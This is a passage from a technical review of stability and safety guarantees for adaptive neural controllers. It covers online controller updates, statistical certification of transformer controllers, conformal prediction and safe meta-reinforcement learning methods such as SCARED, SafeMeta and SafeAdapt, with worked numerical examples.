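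*Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) gives conditions under which a robot can replace its controller any number of times without losing stability. The design resembles Youla-REN. The plant must be stable, or a base controller must already stabilize it, and a REN with limited gain reacts to disturbances reconstructed from a model. At each update, gradient descent fits new weights to the current task, and the new network starts with an empty memory. Its first input is the current state, followed by the disturbances as they arrive.

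That first input makes frequent updates dangerous. In the earlier example, x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + q(t) + w(t), the correction could be 3·x every time if each new network had a gain of 3 and the robot updated at every step. x would then grow by a factor of 3.5 per step, even though each network would be harmless if it were not replaced.

Let G be the gain of the stabilized plant and M the gain of the new network. Between two updates, the size of the trajectory is at most

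G·(M + 1)·(|x| + size of the disturbances)

where x is the state at the update. Saccani and colleagues assign each update a budget r and permit it only if

G·(M + 1)·|x| ≤ r

Each stretch between updates then adds at most r plus a fixed multiple of the disturbances. If the sequence of budgets is bounded, bounded disturbances produce a bounded trajectory after any number of updates. A version for total energy requires the squares of the budgets to have a finite sum and the disturbances to have finite energy.

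The rule can run in two ways. In the *time-scheduled* version, the robot attempts an update at regular intervals and calculates the largest gain allowed. With G = 2 and r = 0.8, the largest gain is 3 when |x| = 0.1 and 1 when |x| = 0.2. When |x| is 0.4 or above, the robot keeps its old controller. In the *state-triggered* version, the designer fixes the maximum gain, here 3, and the robot waits to update until |x| falls to 0.1.

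A half-trained network may perform poorly, but it can't destabilize the loop, because stability depends only on the gain and the size of the state. The bound can be loose, however. With these numbers and disturbances of at most 0.05, it permits deviations of up to 0.8 + 8 × 0.05 = 1.2, whereas under the base controller alone, a deviation that starts at 0.1 would never exceed 0.1.

In the energy version, the budgets must also shrink toward zero. If each budget is half the previous one, the state-triggered thresholds are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. If disturbances persist, the state may eventually fail to fall to the next threshold, and adaptation then ends.

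The experiments simulated point-mass robots with friction. In one, two robots passed through a narrow valley and tried to update their controller every 0.1 seconds. Over 50 runs, their average cost was 35.1% lower than with a controller trained once in advance, and 40.3% lower when two sudden pushes disturbed the robots. In the other, a robot followed a circle while avoiding two moving obstacles. It updated its network at every 0.05-second step and achieved a lower cost than both the fixed controller and a planner that recalculated its actions at each step. A real robot would have to complete each update, up to 100 gradient steps, within 50 milliseconds.

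The theorem guarantees only that the robots' trajectories stay bounded. The robots avoided obstacles because the cost function penalized collisions. In both experiments, the task or the disturbances changed, but the robot's model of the plant stayed correct. Saccani and colleagues leave robustness to a wrong model for future work. A robot that has just picked up an unfamiliar load has a wrong model and probably a large deviation, so the rule may block the update when the update would be most useful.

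### How much of this applies to a transformer

| Method | Must the plant already be stabilized? | Role of the plant model | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | No | The proof is about the model | Long runs and large networks |
| Gu and colleagues | No | Linear part known, the rest bounded | Stable controllers that fail the inequality |
| Barbara and colleagues | Yes | Exact, or with a bounded error | Strong corrections when the model is poor |
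| Saccani and colleagues | Yes | Exact | Updates while the deviation is large |

Smith and colleagues' cart-pole controller is a transformer that reads a window of recent measurements and its own past actions. Because each action can affect the next, a measurement can keep influencing the controller after it has left the window. The controller therefore may not be easier to analyze than a recurrent network, even though its window has a fixed length. Feedback through past actions can be unstable even when the window is one step long. For example, the rule u(t) = 1.1·u(t−1) uses only the previous action, but its output grows without bound from any nonzero starting value.

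If the window contains only measurements or surprises, the memory really is finite, and the remaining question is how large the gain can be. An *attention layer*, the main component of a transformer, outputs a weighted average of stored values. The weights depend on how well each stored entry matches the current input. Suppose the layer stores the values m and −m, the input is z, and the two weights are proportional to e^(z·m) and e^(−z·m). The output is then

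m·tanh(z·m)

This never exceeds m, but its slope at z = 0 is m², so recorded signals ten times larger make the layer a hundred times more sensitive to its input there. No single limit on sensitivity holds for every possible record, so the contraction guarantee for Youla-REN covers such a layer only if the size of its inputs is limited.

Even with such a limit, the usual calculation multiplies together the worst-case gain of each layer. Six layers that can each amplify a change tenfold give a combined bound of one million. To satisfy the small-gain theorem, the rest of the loop would need a gain below one millionth. The transformer's actual gain may be far lower than the bound, but a proof of this kind has to use the bound.

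If a base controller already stabilizes the plant, the designer can easily get a cruder guarantee by limiting the size of the transformer's correction, whatever its context contains. In the example with a plant gain of 2 and disturbances of at most 0.05, limiting corrections to ±0.1 keeps a plant that starts at zero within 2 × (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.3 of zero.

The limit also restricts how much the transformer can help. If a heavy load raises a from 1.2 to 1.8, the system under the base controller becomes x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + q(t) + w(t), which is unstable. Corrections of ±0.1 can then counter the worst disturbances only while |x| is at most 0.5. Larger corrections would help, but would also loosen the guarantee for the original plant.

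Smith and colleagues' transformer imitates optimal control and has no base controller. For transformers of this kind, researchers have turned to guarantees that are statistical or that hold only in a limited region of the state space.

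## What can be certified by testing the controller many times?

A tester can obtain a statistical guarantee by running the closed loop many times under randomly drawn conditions, counting the failures, and calculating how high the true failure probability could plausibly be. This requires neither a Lyapunov function nor access to the network's weights.

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.031 and n = 96, this is about 0.05. A controller that fails more than 3.1% of the time would therefore pass 96 trials in a row less than about 5% of the time, so after 96 trials without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3.1%.

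After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. A bound of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. At one minute per trial, a single robot would need almost six years of continuous testing. Kumar and colleagues gave RMA five trials per indoor task, and even five successes out of five would leave a bound of 45%. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) argues similarly that showing a car's safety system allows less than one fatality per billion hours takes a multiple of a billion hours of testing.

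When some trials fail, the *Clopper–Pearson* method finds the value of p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the one-in-a-million bound from 3.0 million to 4.7 million.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, build an acceptance test on this method for buyers who can send a policy observations and receive actions but cannot inspect it. They count an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, so a policy can't pass by ending every episode immediately. They repeat the test at different levels of sensor and motor noise to map where the policy is reliable enough. They reset the simulator before each episode to keep the trials independent. For a controller with memory, the reset must also clear that memory, so the result describes a robot whose memory is cleared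 before each job.

The 95% confidence also depends on the tester having planned only one test. If the true failure probability is 3.1%, a developer who repeats the 96-trial test 20 times has an almost two-in-three chance of getting at least one test with no failures.

### Certificates for a transformer on 28 systems

*Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2026) trained a single transformer to imitate optimal linear control on simulated systems ranging from a car suspension to a two-armed robot. The objective is quadratic with weights Q and R, as in online linear-quadratic control, and the optimal action in state x is −K·x, where K depends on the plant. The transformer receives Q, R, the current state and the previous 12 states, which cover about a quarter of a second. It doesn't receive the plant's equations or its own past actions.

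The way the state changes under optimal control doesn't always reveal the plant, although Bin Mohaya and colleagues argue that it does. For the plant x(t+1) = a·x + u with cost x² + u², the best gain is 0.618 if a = 1 and 1.618 if a = 2. Both loops multiply the state by 0.382 at every step, so their records of states look identical. If the transformer used the gain for a = 1 on the plant with a = 2, the deviation would grow by 38% per step. Such confusion is less likely in the experiments, because each plant's parameters stay within 10% of a known design and the software scales the network's inputs and outputs using statistics for that design.

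Training covered 15 of the 28 systems. For each of the other 13, the researchers further trained a separate copy of the network on data from that system. None of 9,675 simulated runs became unstable. The median cost was 0.022% above optimal on the 15 training systems and 0.19% above optimal on the other 13.

However, the 450 runs on each training system were not independent, because they combined each of ten versions of the plant with nine cost settings and five starting states. If all 450 had been independent, they would put an upper bound of 0.7% on the probability of instability. If the version of the plant alone determined whether a run was stable, there would be only ten independent trials, and the bound would be 26%.

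A follow-up subtitled *Closed-Loop Certification and Near-Optimality Guarantees* solves this problem by drawing a new plant, cost setting and starting state for every run. In it, Bin Mohaya and colleagues (2026) measure each run by its relative excess cost:

X = Σ eᵀ·W·e / (x₀ᵀ·P·x₀)

Here e is the difference between the transformer's action and the optimal one, x₀ is the starting state, and x₀ᵀ·P·x₀ is the lowest possible cost from there. The matrix W = R + Bᵀ·P·B converts action errors into cost, where B describes how actions affect the plant. In the scalar example with a = 1, P is 1.618 and W is 2.618. If the transformer applies −0.5 at x = 1 instead of the optimal −0.618 and acts optimally afterward, the error adds 2.618 × 0.118² = 0.036 to the cost, so X is about 2.3%.

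For each system, the researchers ran 200 trials and took the largest X as a threshold. They then ran 1,000 new trials, counted how many exceeded the threshold, and calculated the Clopper–Pearson bound. A selection shows how much the certificates differ:

| System | Network | Threshold for excess cost | Violations in 1,000 runs | 95% bound on violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Shared | 0.0005% | 16 | 2.4% |
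| Simple pendulum | Shared | 2% | 2 | 0.6% |
| Flexible-joint robot | Shared | 24% | 3 | 0.8% |
| Three masses on springs | Fine-tuned copy | 2% | 21 | 3.0% |
| Segway | Fine-tuned copy | 600% | 1 | 0.5% |
| Inverted pendulum | Fine-tuned copy | 1,100% | 6 | 1.2% |

All 28 bounds on the violation probability are below 3.1%, or below 3.8% after correcting for making 28 claims at once. Twenty systems have thresholds below 10%, including 13 of the 15 that used the shared network.

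A violation here means only that a run's cost exceeded the threshold, so a high threshold makes the certificate weak even if violations are rare. The inverted pendulum and the Segway, which both fall over without control, have by far the highest thresholds. The pendulum's threshold is 12 times the optimal cost.

The certificates for the 13 unseen systems do not cover pure in-context adaptation, because the researchers had adjusted the networks' weights for those systems. The other 15 systems all used the same weights, but the context had to account only for parameter changes of up to 10%. The simulations had no noise, and each certificate covers 500 steps, or ten seconds.

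Bin Mohaya and colleagues also prove a guarantee with no time limit. If the transformer's action error stays below some limit c while every state in the window lies in a given region, a smaller region inside it is invariant. In the scalar example, the loop is x(t+1) = 0.382·x + e, where e is the action error. If |x| starts below c/0.618, it stays below that value, which is about 0.16 for c = 0.1.

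They do not calculate this region for any of the 28 systems. Their formula for c adds the largest output the network could produce to the largest correct action, so it would also cover a network that always outputs zero. That network can't keep an unstable plant inside a bounded region, so the theorem's conditions can't hold for unstable plants with this c. A useful guarantee for unstable plants would need a limit based on the network's actual accuracy.

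The researchers tested containment statistically on four simple systems. Every run that started inside the chosen region stayed there for all 500 steps. On each system, at most five of 1,000 runs started outside the region, which bounds the probability of containment failure at 1.1%.

### How the length of the context changes the result

Smith and colleagues tested fixed weights on plants whose parameters varied much more. Their transformer had an 86% success rate on cart-poles with the longest context, 50 steps, and generally did worse with shorter ones. It still balanced some cart-poles with a context of one step, which is too short to determine three unknown parameters. The researchers attribute this to a memorized default behavior, since a version with half the training balanced none at that length. A success rate therefore reflects both adaptation and a default that happens to suit many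 plants.

More context barely helped the network that Smith and colleagues trained on clean recordings. It balanced 2% of the cart-poles with five steps of context and 5% with 50.

They also tested the *acrobot*, a two-link arm with a motor only at its elbow, which must swing up and balance. The transformer had a 74% success rate on 50 acrobots from the training range, compared with 26% for a conventional controller designed for the average acrobot. Even the expert controllers, which knew the parameters, failed in about a third of the runs generated for training. An LSTM did at least as well as the transformer on these acrobots at every context length above one step. On unfamiliar acrobots, with 50 steps of context, the transformer succeeded 22% of the time and the LSTM 14%.

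Smith and colleagues suggest that the longest context lowered success on heavier, longer cart-poles because extra context can introduce misleading correlations. Testing a network with 25 steps of context therefore doesn't certify it with 50. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also notes that changing the observation history changes the system being evaluated.

The test results bound the failure probability only loosely. Fourteen failures in 100 cart-poles give a 95% upper bound of 21%, and 13 failures in 50 acrobots give a bound of 38%. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy. Distinguishing the transformer's 86% success rate on cart-poles from the conventional controller's 78% takes about as many trials, so with 100 cart-poles the difference could be due to chance.

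The definition of success is also lenient. An acrobot had to stay near upright for only three seconds. The cart-pole test checked the pole's angle and speed near the end of the run but not the cart's position, so a cart could pass after rolling farther than a real track would allow.

### What a pass rate leaves out

The bound applies only to plants drawn from the same distribution the tester sampled, and it is an average over those plants. A failure probability of 1% could mean that every robot fails in 1% of its runs, or that one robot in a hundred fails every time.

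A certificate for the first ten seconds of operation doesn't carry over to the next ten, which start with whatever state and memory the first ten left behind. An eight-hour shift contains 2,880 such periods. In the cart-pole tests, the original recording had left the context window after 1.25 seconds, and from then on the controller relied on data its own actions had produced.

**Dependence between trials.** Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model with two numbers, the overall failure probability x and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The chance of n successes in a row is

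(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)·x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If the trials are independent, λ equals x and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. With x = 0.031 and λ = 0.9, the chance of 96 clean trials is 71%, compared with 5% if the trials were independent, and ruling out this failure rate with 95% confidence would take about 930 clean trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that when λ = 1, any number of clean trials gives no more evidence than one.

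Failures can cluster because the first one corrupts the software's internal state, which is a risk for a robot that keeps its memory between jobs. Salako and Zhao also show that a long run of successes can eventually reduce an assessor's justified confidence. If the assessor has some doubt that the test results are independent, such a run may be evidence that the tests were too easy or that the tester missed failures.

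If one history in a billion makes the robot fail, random testing will almost never find it, but an opponent who knows that history and can create it can cause the failure every time. Finding such histories requires a deliberate search for the worst case.

### Does conformal prediction relax these limits?

*Conformal prediction* uses the errors in past runs to bound the error in the next one, without assuming any particular distribution. The 200-run thresholds above work similarly. If 201 runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, each is equally likely to have the largest excess cost. The chance that the last run exceeds the other 200 is then at most 1/201, or about 0.5%. This is an average over possible sets of 200 runs, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that new runs exceed more often. For the three masses on springs, 2.1% of the new runs exceeded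 the threshold.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, so the method tolerates some dependence between trials. But new kinds of plants, longer histories and interference from an opponent all break exchangeability.

Changing the controller can also invalidate the certification. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that learns how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths. If the car uses the result to drive faster, pedestrians behave differently, and the old data no longer apply. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an *endogenous distribution shift*.

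The same can happen without pedestrians. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), the real plant follows ẋ = −(1 + x)·u, while the designer's model is ẋ = u. The state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below zero. A controller that always applies u = −0.3 is safe, because x only grows. Data from its runs give a conformal limit of about 1.34 on the model's error. A new controller that uses this limit as a safety margin starts with u at 0.84 or more, which pushes x up in the model but down in the real plant, and every run becomes unsafe. The limit fails because the model's error also depends on u, and under the new controller it starts at about 2.5 or more.

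To prevent this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the controller in rounds and add an allowance for how much each update could increase the error. Suppose the current limit is 2, new data suggest 1, and any change in the limit changes the error by at most 0.3 times that amount. The next limit is then 1.23, because 1 + 0.3 × (2 − 1.23) = 1.23. In a simulated maze with a target of 90%, the error stayed within the limit in 99.8% of runs, compared with 87.2% when the researchers recalibrated without the allowance and 66.8% when they calibrated only once. All three versions stayed in the safe region, so the allowance made the error bound valid but didn't prevent any collisions in this test.

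*Adaptive* conformal prediction adjusts its limit as errors arrive, but it guarantees only the long-run average share of correct predictions. An average of 95% over 1,000 steps allows 50 misses in a row, which would last one second at 50 steps per second. *Weighted* conformal prediction requires the designer to estimate how much more likely each observation is under the new conditions than under the old ones.

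In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) avoid that estimate when only the policy changes, because they can calculate how likely each policy is to choose an action. They limit how much more likely the new policy is to choose any action than a known safe policy is. For a single decision, if the safe policy causes harm 1% of the time and the limit is a factor of three, the new policy causes harm at most 3% of the time. They tested the method on medical questions, active learning and the design of biological molecules.

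A robot makes many decisions in a row, and the factors multiply, so a limit of 1.01 per step allows a factor of about 145 over 500 steps. The method also requires policies that choose actions at random, but many robot controllers always give the same action for the same history.

Conformal prediction can therefore cover a changed plant or an altered history only if the designer can limit the effect of the change in advance. The method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculates an allowance that grows exponentially with the length of the run. The allowance also depends on how sensitive the controller is to its inputs, which is hard to bound tightly for a large transformer.

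## Can a meta-trained agent stay within a safety budget while it is still adapting?

Smith and colleagues' transformer copied an expert that knew the parameters of every cart-pole. Many tasks have no such expert, so a controller has to learn them by trial and error. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains a network on many tasks so that it can quickly learn a new one. But a robot that learns about hazards by encountering them can cause harm before it has adapted, and recent work tries to limit that harm in advance.

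### How training produces a learner

Duan and colleagues introduced one of the first such methods, RL², in 2016. A recurrent network plays several episodes, or complete attempts, of the same task in a row. It receives its last action and reward as inputs and keeps its hidden state from one episode to the next. Training maximizes the total reward over all the episodes, then moves on to another task. Exploring in one episode can increase the reward in later ones, so the network learns to explore early.

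Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin and colleagues published in 2023, copies a learning process instead. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm practices on many tasks, and its complete histories, from clumsy beginnings to skilled behavior, become training data. A transformer then learns to predict each action by minimizing

−log π(A | S, H)

where π(A | S, H) is the probability it gives to the action A that the algorithm took in state S after history H. Since the actions improve along each history, good predictions have to continue the improvement. According to Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Laskin and colleagues also coined the term *in-context reinforcement learning* (ICRL).

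The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, from Lee and colleagues, learns to predict the best action in each state from examples supplied by a policy that has already solved the task. An ideally trained network with the same loss gives each action the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. Picking actions with these probabilities can be unsafe. Suppose a robot can take a left or a right shortcut, exactly one of which has a pit, and the left one is clear in 90% of training tasks. The network goes left 90% of the time, so the robot falls into a pit in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. A longer detour would be safe in every task, but the training data never include it because it is never the best action.

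Researchers have long suspected that such networks run a learning algorithm internally. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, proved that a simplified attention layer can carry out SARSA, a classical algorithm that estimates the value of each action:

δᵢ = rᵢ₊₁ + γ·w·φᵢ⁺ − w·φᵢ

new w = w + (α/n)·Σ δᵢ·φᵢ

Here φᵢ is a list of numbers describing the i-th recorded state and action, φᵢ⁺ describes the next pair, and w converts each list into an estimated value. The reward is r, γ discounts later rewards, α is the step size and n is the number of recorded steps. For example, if an action has an estimated value of 2, earns a reward of 1 and leads to an action with an estimated value of 3, then γ = 0.9 gives δ = 1 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.7. With α = 0.5 and only this step in the record, the estimate rises to 2.85.

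The layer does this by comparing each recorded step with a final entry that holds w. One weight matrix makes each comparison equal δᵢ, another multiplies that by α·φᵢ, and the layer averages the products over the record. Liang and Lai also proved that training finds such weights if it starts close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough. In experiments on small random tasks, the trained layers had the predicted structure and performed well on new tasks.

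The layer in the proof takes w as an explicit input and outputs its updated value, while a separate rule chooses the actions, some of them at random. The proof shows that attention can implement trial-and-error learning, but not that a large robot policy learns this way. SARSA also doesn't distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones that lower the reward, unless the designer includes the danger in the reward.

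### A budget for every episode

Safe reinforcement learning usually models danger separately from reward, using a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds the costs and the limit δ on expected cost described earlier.

For an agent that plays K episodes on a new task, Moeini and colleagues set the goal

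maximize E[G₁ + … + G_K], subject to E[C_k] ≤ δ for every k

where G_k is the total reward of episode k and C_k its total cost. The constraint applies to each episode separately. Expected costs of 17, 2, 2, 2 and 2 average 5, which would satisfy a budget of 5 for the average, but the first episode alone exceeds it by 12. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise asks for performance that improves across episodes within a budget.

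The first episode is the hardest because the context is still empty and the agent has only what it learned in training. In SafeDarkRoom, one of Moeini and colleagues' tests, an agent searches a 9 × 9 grid for a goal. It can't see the goal or the 25 obstacles, and each step onto an obstacle counts 1 against the safety budget. If the obstacles were spread evenly, entering four unexplored cells would use 4 × 25/81 ≈ 1.2 on average, which exceeds a budget of 1. An agent that stands still stays within the budget but never finds the goal. The agent therefore has to limit its exploration, then use the recorded collisions to choose a better path in later episodes.

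### SCARED

Moeini and colleagues' method, SCARED, trains a transformer by reinforcement learning across many tasks, with past costs as part of its context. The textbook way to enforce the constraints would be to give each episode its own price per unit of cost, called a *Lagrange multiplier*. But then the designer would have to fix the number of episodes in advance, and the multipliers for late episodes would be updated less often, which destabilizes training. SCARED uses a single multiplier λ and charges only for cost above the budget:

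L = E[G₁ + … + G_K] − λ·Σ max(E[C_k] − δ, 0)

Training alternates between finding the policy that maximizes L and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(λ + η·(largest E[C_k] − δ), 0)

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises as long as the worst episode is over budget.

Suppose there is one episode with a budget of 5, and the agent can choose any expected cost x from 0 to 10 for a reward of 3·x. If the penalty weight λ is below 3, going over budget still increases the objective, so the agent chooses x = 10 and λ rises. Once λ is above 3, the best choice is x = 5, which uses exactly the whole budget. If the formula also rewarded unspent budget, then at λ = 4 the objective would be 3·x − 4·(x − 5) = 20 − x, and the agent would do best by choosing x = 0, which gives no reward. With several episodes, unspent budget in one could also offset an excess in another.

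A *fixed point* is a policy and a multiplier that both training steps leave unchanged. Moeini and colleagues prove that the policy at every fixed point is optimal and meets the budget in every episode, and that every optimal policy is part of some fixed point. The theorem assumes that expected rewards and costs are bounded and change continuously with the policy, and that an optimal policy within the budget exists. It also assumes *zero duality gap*, which means that the original problem has the same optimal value as the version that replaces the budget constraint with a penalty weighted by the multiplier.

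The policy step must find the best policy overall, which gradient training of a transformer cannot guarantee. Moeini and colleagues don't prove that training reaches a fixed point. Their program also uses costs from individual sampled episodes instead of exact expectations, so the theorem describes an idealized version of it.

SCARED also gives the policy its *cost-to-go*, the budget left in the current episode. If the budget is 5, three collisions leave 2. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) makes the remaining budget part of the system's state, because the set of acceptable actions depends on it. For SCARED, this state contains the physical state, the history and the remaining budget. SCARED trains on randomly drawn budgets, so a user can choose a new one at deployment without retraining. But the remaining budget is only an input to the policy, and nothing in SCARED blocks an action that would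 exceed it.

### How cost changed in the tests

All the tests were simulations. SafeDarkMujoco is a version of SafeDarkRoom with continuous movement, in which a simple robot or a car can't sense the obstacles from a distance. In both environments, goals and obstacles clustered near the center during training and near the edges during testing. SafeVelocity tests two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, at target speeds that are within the training range but weren't used in training.

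Moeini and colleagues compared SCARED with a safe form of Algorithm Distillation, which copies the histories of a conventional safe learning algorithm. They also tested two methods that update their weights on each new task, SafeMeta and a penalized version of MAML, a method that trains starting weights from which a few gradient steps suffice. They report the results as curves:

| Method | What happened over successive episodes |
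|---|---|
| SCARED | Reward rose and cost fell in every environment |
| Safe Algorithm Distillation | Slower, weaker improvement in SafeDarkRoom; cost did not fall in SafeDarkMujoco; with Ant, cost rose and reward fell |
| SafeMeta | Higher reward in SafeVelocity, but no fewer violations |
| MAML with penalty | No safe and successful adaptation in any environment |

SCARED's cost fell over time, so it was highest in the early episodes, when the agent knew least. These curves also average over 100 budgets, which ranged from 1 to 10 in SafeDarkRoom, so an average cost of 4 would look acceptable even if episodes with a budget of 1 also had a cost of 4.

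Separate plots show the results for each budget. As the budget grew, SCARED earned more reward, and its highest episode cost stayed close to the budget. The other methods did not adjust consistently to the budget. Moeini and colleagues write that nearly all of SCARED's episodes respected the budget, but they do not say how many exceeded it.

Safe Algorithm Distillation did poorly partly because of what it copies. For the continuous tasks, the histories deliberately include unsafe early exploration, so a faithful copy would start out unsafe too. In SafeDarkRoom, its context held 100 steps, just over three full-length episodes, while SCARED's held 1,500, but a longer context made Safe Algorithm Distillation worse. It also used about 4 million steps of simulated experience in SafeDarkRoom, compared with SCARED's 1 million.

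SCARED did worse with a short context. Its training histories contained either 50 episodes of up to 30 steps or 20 episodes of up to 75 steps, so they had at most 1,500 steps, which is also the length of the context. A robot that runs for more than 1,500 steps begins to lose its record of the first hazards it found.

The shift from center to edge is harder than mixing old and new positions at random, but it is still limited. Moeini and colleagues prove that the training and test layouts become completely different as a parameter α grows without limit, but the experiments used α = 0.5. If their formula uses ordinary straight-line distance, the training and test distributions of a single obstacle's position still overlap by about half at that value. The movement rules and collision cost were also the same in training and testing, so the experiments don't show what happens with an unfamiliar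 kind of hazard.

### What the budget doesn't rule out

A limit on expected cost also limits the chance of a high-cost episode. If costs are never negative and average at most δ, the chance that an episode costs m times δ or more is at most 1/m. With a budget of 5, up to one episode in ten could cost 50. To limit serious accidents, the designer could set the cost of a crash to 1 and the budget to 0.01, which keeps the chance of a crash to at most 1% per episode. Over 50 episodes, the chance of at least one crash could still be as high as 50%. SCARED's tests almost always used budgets of 1 or more, for hazards that an agent could hit repeatedly and keep going.

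*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can stay within its safety budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. This is one reason to check each action, as *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with a shield.

An expected cost averaged over many tasks can be within budget even if every episode on one task goes far over it. Moeini and colleagues state their constraint for a new task, but training can optimize only over the tasks it samples, and the theorem does not account for the difference between those tasks and the new one.

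Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, replace the budget with the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state. They calculate it for a pair (x, b), where x is the physical state and b is the agent's belief about which task it faces. The best achievable probability follows a recursive rule:

Q(x, b, u) = Σ P(o)·V(x′, b′), and V(x, b) = the largest Q over all actions u

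The sum runs over everything the agent might observe after action u, where x′ is the new state and b′ is the updated belief. Q is zero in an unsafe state.

Suppose a robot estimates a 20% chance that the floor is slippery, in which case driving on at full speed would cause a crash. Driving on therefore has a safety probability of 80%. The robot could instead tap its brakes first, which reveals the floor's condition but causes a crash on 5% of slippery floors. If it can then proceed safely either way, its safety probability is 1 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 99%. Unlike a budget, this calculation favors gathering information before taking a risk.

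To make the learning stable, Li and colleagues discount the future, which is equivalent to measuring the probability that the agent stays safe until a random stopping time. This can make a policy look much safer than it is over a long run. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy with a 0.1% chance of failure at every step scores about 91%, although it will fail eventually. A neural network also has to approximate the belief, so the exact theory doesn't carry over to the trained agent.

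All these methods need a measurement of cost or danger. A robot that doesn't detect a scratch it leaves on a table can't learn from its context to avoid the next one. A falsified record of rewards or costs could also mislead the robot. Moeini and colleagues say their method doesn't eliminate risk from unmodeled hazards or adversarial conditions, and they recommend human oversight and additional safeguards.

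### Staying safe while the weights change

Methods that update weights can restrict each update directly. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives an early guarantee, which limits violations only on average over a series of tasks. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) presents SafeMeta, the method that Moeini and colleagues used for comparison. Xu and Zhu claim that it provides *anytime safety*, meaning that every policy the agent uses during adaptation meets the expected-cost constraint.

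SafeMeta starts from a policy that meets the constraint in every training task. On a new task, it changes the probability of each action according to

new π(a|s) ∝ old π(a|s) · exp((A − u·A_c)/η)

where A is how much more reward the action brings than the old policy's average, A_c is how much more cost it brings, u is a price on cost, and η limits the size of the change. Suppose two actions start out equally likely, and one of them has A = 1 and A_c = 1 while the other has zero for both. With η = 1 and no price on cost, the first action's probability rises to 73%. With u = 2, it falls to 27%.

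If η is large enough and the starting policy is safe, each step produces a safe policy that performs at least as well as the one before. But the formula needs A and A_c for the new task. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) points out that the guarantee therefore assumes the agent knows the task. A robot that has just arrived in a new building would have to estimate A and A_c from experience, and its estimates could be wrong.

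The guarantee also involves a choice between safety and performance. To satisfy the constraint strictly, Xu and Zhu compare their policy with one that stays below the budget by some margin. This margin grows with the differences between tasks and with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99. Without the margin, the adapted policy can come close to the true optimum but may exceed the budget by up to that margin. In simulations of walking and collision avoidance, they report strict constraint compliance and up to 50% less computing time at deployment. Moeini and colleagues' less favorable results don't contradict the theorem, since its conditions may not have held in their environments.

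Ni and Kamgarpour drop the assumption that the agent knows the task. Training produces high-reward policies for different tasks and one cautious policy that is safe in all those tasks. On a new task, the agent begins with the cautious policy. It then mixes in the most promising of the others, discarding any whose results differ too much from those predicted.

Suppose the budget is 2, the cautious policy costs 1 on average, and an untested policy could cost as much as 11. The agent can then use the untested policy in one episode out of ten, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. As evidence accumulates that the untested policy costs less, the agent can use it more often. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture used during this process satisfies the constraint. However, the agent chooses one policy at the start of each episode and keeps it to the end, so although the mixture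 above is safe in expectation, one episode in ten runs an untested policy without restriction.

The proof assumes that some policy is safe in every possible task by a margin, and that the new task comes from the training distribution. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the experience needed, and Ni and Kamgarpour prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. In a 7 × 7 grid world with ten test tasks, their method lost about half as much reward while learning as the best alternative. All the methods, including SafeMeta, explored safely there.

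*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) starts from a policy that is safe on an old task and certifies how far each weight can move before the policy might choose an unsafe action on that task. Any gradient method can then train the policy on a new task, as long as it moves each weight that leaves its certified range back to the nearest limit.

Suppose a policy gives a safe action a score of 3 and an unsafe one a score of 1, stores each score as a single weight, and picks the action with the higher score. If each weight can move by at most 0.9, the safe score stays at or above 2.1 and the unsafe score at or below 1.9, so the policy still picks the safe action. If a training step raises the unsafe score to 2.5, SafeAdapt resets it to 1.9. In a deep network, each weight affects many scores, so SafeAdapt computes bounds layer by layer. These bounds loosen as the network gets deeper,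 which shrinks the region of weights it can certify as safe.

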